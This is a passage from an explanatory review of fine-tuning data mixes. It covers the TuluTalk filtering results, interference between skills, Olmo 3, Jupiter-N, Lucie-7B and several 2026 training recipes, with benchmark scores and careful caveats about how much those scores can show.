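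More than 80% of the prompts in both mixes were rated "good" or "excellent". About 10% were rated "poor" or "very poor", usually because they were unclear or lacked context. Poor prompts tended to get poor answers in single exchanges but often got good ones in longer conversations, because the user clarified the request in a later turn. This is a reason to keep whole conversations, not just the first message, when using vague real prompts.

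Djuhera and colleagues first tried strict filtering on 100,000 examples from each mix. They kept only examples with "excellent" prompts, and also required a top score for longer conversations and an above-median reward for single exchanges. Llama 3.1 8B scored lower on IFEval and HumanEval when trained on the resulting 80,000 examples than when trained on either unfiltered sample. The filter had cut requests for information to 12% of the data, from 25% in Tülu 3 and 20% in SmolTalk, and many instruction-following examples were in that category.

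They then added 3,000 examples from the categories that had shrunk, using slightly lower standards. This raised GSM8K from 66.6 to 69.5 and HumanEval from 48.8 to 51.2, a gain of only four problems. IFEval, the main reason for the change, fell from 64.4 to 63.9. Even after the change, the model trained on the filtered data averaged 48.6, just below the 48.9 for the unfiltered SmolTalk sample.

Applying the same recipe to the full mixes produced TuluTalk, which has 808,000 examples. The table shows how Llama 3.1 8B scored after training on each mix.

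| Test | Tülu 3 mix | SmolTalk | TuluTalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 74.1 | 74.5 | 74.8 |
| GSM8K | 74.4 | 74.8 | 74.8 |
| MATH | 12.3 | 10.4 | 12.0 |
| HumanEval | 58.5 | 54.5 | 56.5 |
| BBH | 39.1 | 45.5 | 43.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.4 | 55.7 | 53.2 |
| Average of 14 tests | 50.3 | 51.4 | 51.6 |

TuluTalk draws on both the Tülu 3 mix and SmolTalk, but is 14% smaller than the first and 23% smaller than the second. On most tests, the model trained on TuluTalk scored between the models trained on the other two. Its average is slightly higher because it avoids the low scores each of them gets on some tests. Its lead over the SmolTalk model is only 0.2 points, about what a change of random seed can produce. TuluTalk also gave the best average on four other small models, by 0.2 to 0.5 points, so the advantage is probably real but tiny. The result is better evidence that a developer can discard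 more than half of the combined data without hurting performance than that careful selection improves it.

TuluTalk filters out unclear prompts, which probably removes many that real users wrote. Its scores can't show whether this makes a model worse at answering users' unclear requests, because none of the 14 tests uses a judge to rate open-ended chat.

### When one skill interferes with another

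Developers worry about proportions because training on one skill can damage another. In *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning* (2023), Dong and colleagues tested this with ShareGPT conversations, mathematics and code. Mathematics and coding scores kept rising as they added data, but general ability levelled off after about a thousand examples. Combining the three kinds of data helped when there was little of it, but caused conflicts between skills when there was a lot. The amount of each kind affected performance more than the ratio between them did.

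One study compared training on all the data together with training on one kind after another, which risks losing the earlier skills. It proposes a compromise in which the model first learns mathematics and code, then trains on general conversations with a small share of the mathematics and code data mixed back in.

The early plateau is hard to reconcile with Olmo 3's use of 302,406 WildChat prompts. Kaur and colleagues also reached high chat scores with a few thousand examples. Ettinger and colleagues added WildChat in one large block, so their results don't show how much of the gain a tenth of it would have brought. A large sample may still help with rare kinds of requests that barely affect a benchmark average.

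The Olmo 3 experiments confirm that training data for one skill can weaken another. Adding mathematics to the base mix lowered IFEval from 61.7 to 54.0, even though the number of instruction-following examples stayed the same. Adding WildChat, Flan or Aya lowered it by only one or two points, so dilution alone doesn't explain the drop. Mathematics data may do more harm because its answers follow a fixed pattern that can override a request for a different format.

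Olmo 3 Instruct also follows an order much like the one Dong and colleagues proposed. Its SFT starts from the Think model, which has already trained on over two million reasoning examples, mostly mathematics and code, and then adds chat data and more mathematics and code. In a test of an intermediate 7B model, starting from Think raised MATH from 60.3 to 65.9 and IFEval from 81.0 to 84.7. AlpacaEval 2 only moved from 27.0 to 27.1, so the reasoning examples did not measurably improve chat once the model had its chat data.

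The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller test of whether a model can keep its existing skills while learning something new. The developers adapted Nvidia's Nemotron models with data about British culture, among other things. In trials on a 4-billion-parameter model, IFEval fell from 88.7 to 86.1 and GSM8K from 85.8 to 81.7. Adding "synthetic replay", generated examples meant to preserve old skills, brought IFEval back to 88.2 but left GSM8K at 81.1. The developers changed other settings between runs, and a two-point difference on IFEval's 541 prompts could be noise. For the full 120-billion-parameter model, they also mixed in some of Nemotron's original training data, and instruction following ended up better than before.

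### Human-written and synthetic data in Lucie-7B

In *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset*, Gouvert, Hunter and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one French and English base model in two ways. The human-data version used 214,512 examples that were either written by people or taken from older datasets and fitted into templates. The other version, v1.1, used 1,278,504 synthetic examples and 105,916 others.

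On GSM8K, v1.1 scored nearly 20 points higher than the human-data version, which did no better than the base model. The two scored about the same on tests in several European languages, although only about 6% of v1.1's data was in French.

The advantage of v1.1 can't be credited to synthetic data alone, because v1.1 also had more than six times as many examples as the human-data mix. Almost 200,000 of them were persona mathematics problems from Tülu 3, whereas the human-data mix had no dataset devoted to mathematics. Gouvert and colleagues also tried several other mixes with synthetic data, and v1.1 more than doubled the GSM8K score of the next best. Including synthetic data was therefore not enough by itself, and the mathematics problems probably made much of the difference.

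The comparison has little bearing on real user prompts because its human examples came from annotation projects and templates, not chatbot logs. Gouvert and colleagues counted their 26,436 French WildChat conversations as synthetic because ChatGPT wrote the answers.

### Mixes from 2026

Newer recipes still use WildChat, often without its original answers. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) takes 300,000 WildChat prompts and has a recent Qwen model answer them again while following a written set of principles. Training draws 90% of its examples from these re-answered prompts and 10% from a set of safety prompts. Generating all the answers took only about 160 GPU-hours, so a small team can now replace outdated responses.

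Targeted generation can also be a small final addition. The *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) describes about 3.16 million SFT examples, mostly from open datasets, for a model small enough to run on a phone. The developers sorted the examples into 1,511 narrow categories, used these to set quotas and guide generation, and then generated 116,600 examples, under 4% of the total, to fill gaps. The *Ruyi2 Technical Report* (2026) describes setting proportions by training small models on different mixes, which takes less compute than testing each mix at full size.

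Nvidia has released much of the training data for its Nemotron 3 models. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a shift in SFT towards multi-step or multi-turn tasks, and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) lists a public collection of SFT datasets and RL environments for AI agents. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), which reuses the Nemotron chat data, describes it as synthetic dialogues on a broad range of requests, with particular emphasis on precise instruction following. One dataset is thus used for both breadth and a specific skill, for which Tülu 3 used separate sources. The dialogues could still start from real prompts, since "synthetic" may refer only to the answers.

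Some developers now add targeted data before post-training. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia generated questions modelled on the training sets of public benchmarks and added them late in pretraining. In a test on 100 billion tokens, this raised GPQA from 30.8 to 41.9 and the average coding score from 73.2 to 75.1, while mathematics stayed near 88. The last part of Olmo 3's pretraining also includes instructions and worked reasoning. Targeted prompts may add less in post-training for such models, because they have already been trained on the skill.

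Closed laboratories publish much less. Djuhera and colleagues point out that the post-training data behind most leading models is not public. OpenAI and Meta have disclosed some training on users' ratings, but not what share of a full training mix comes from user conversations.
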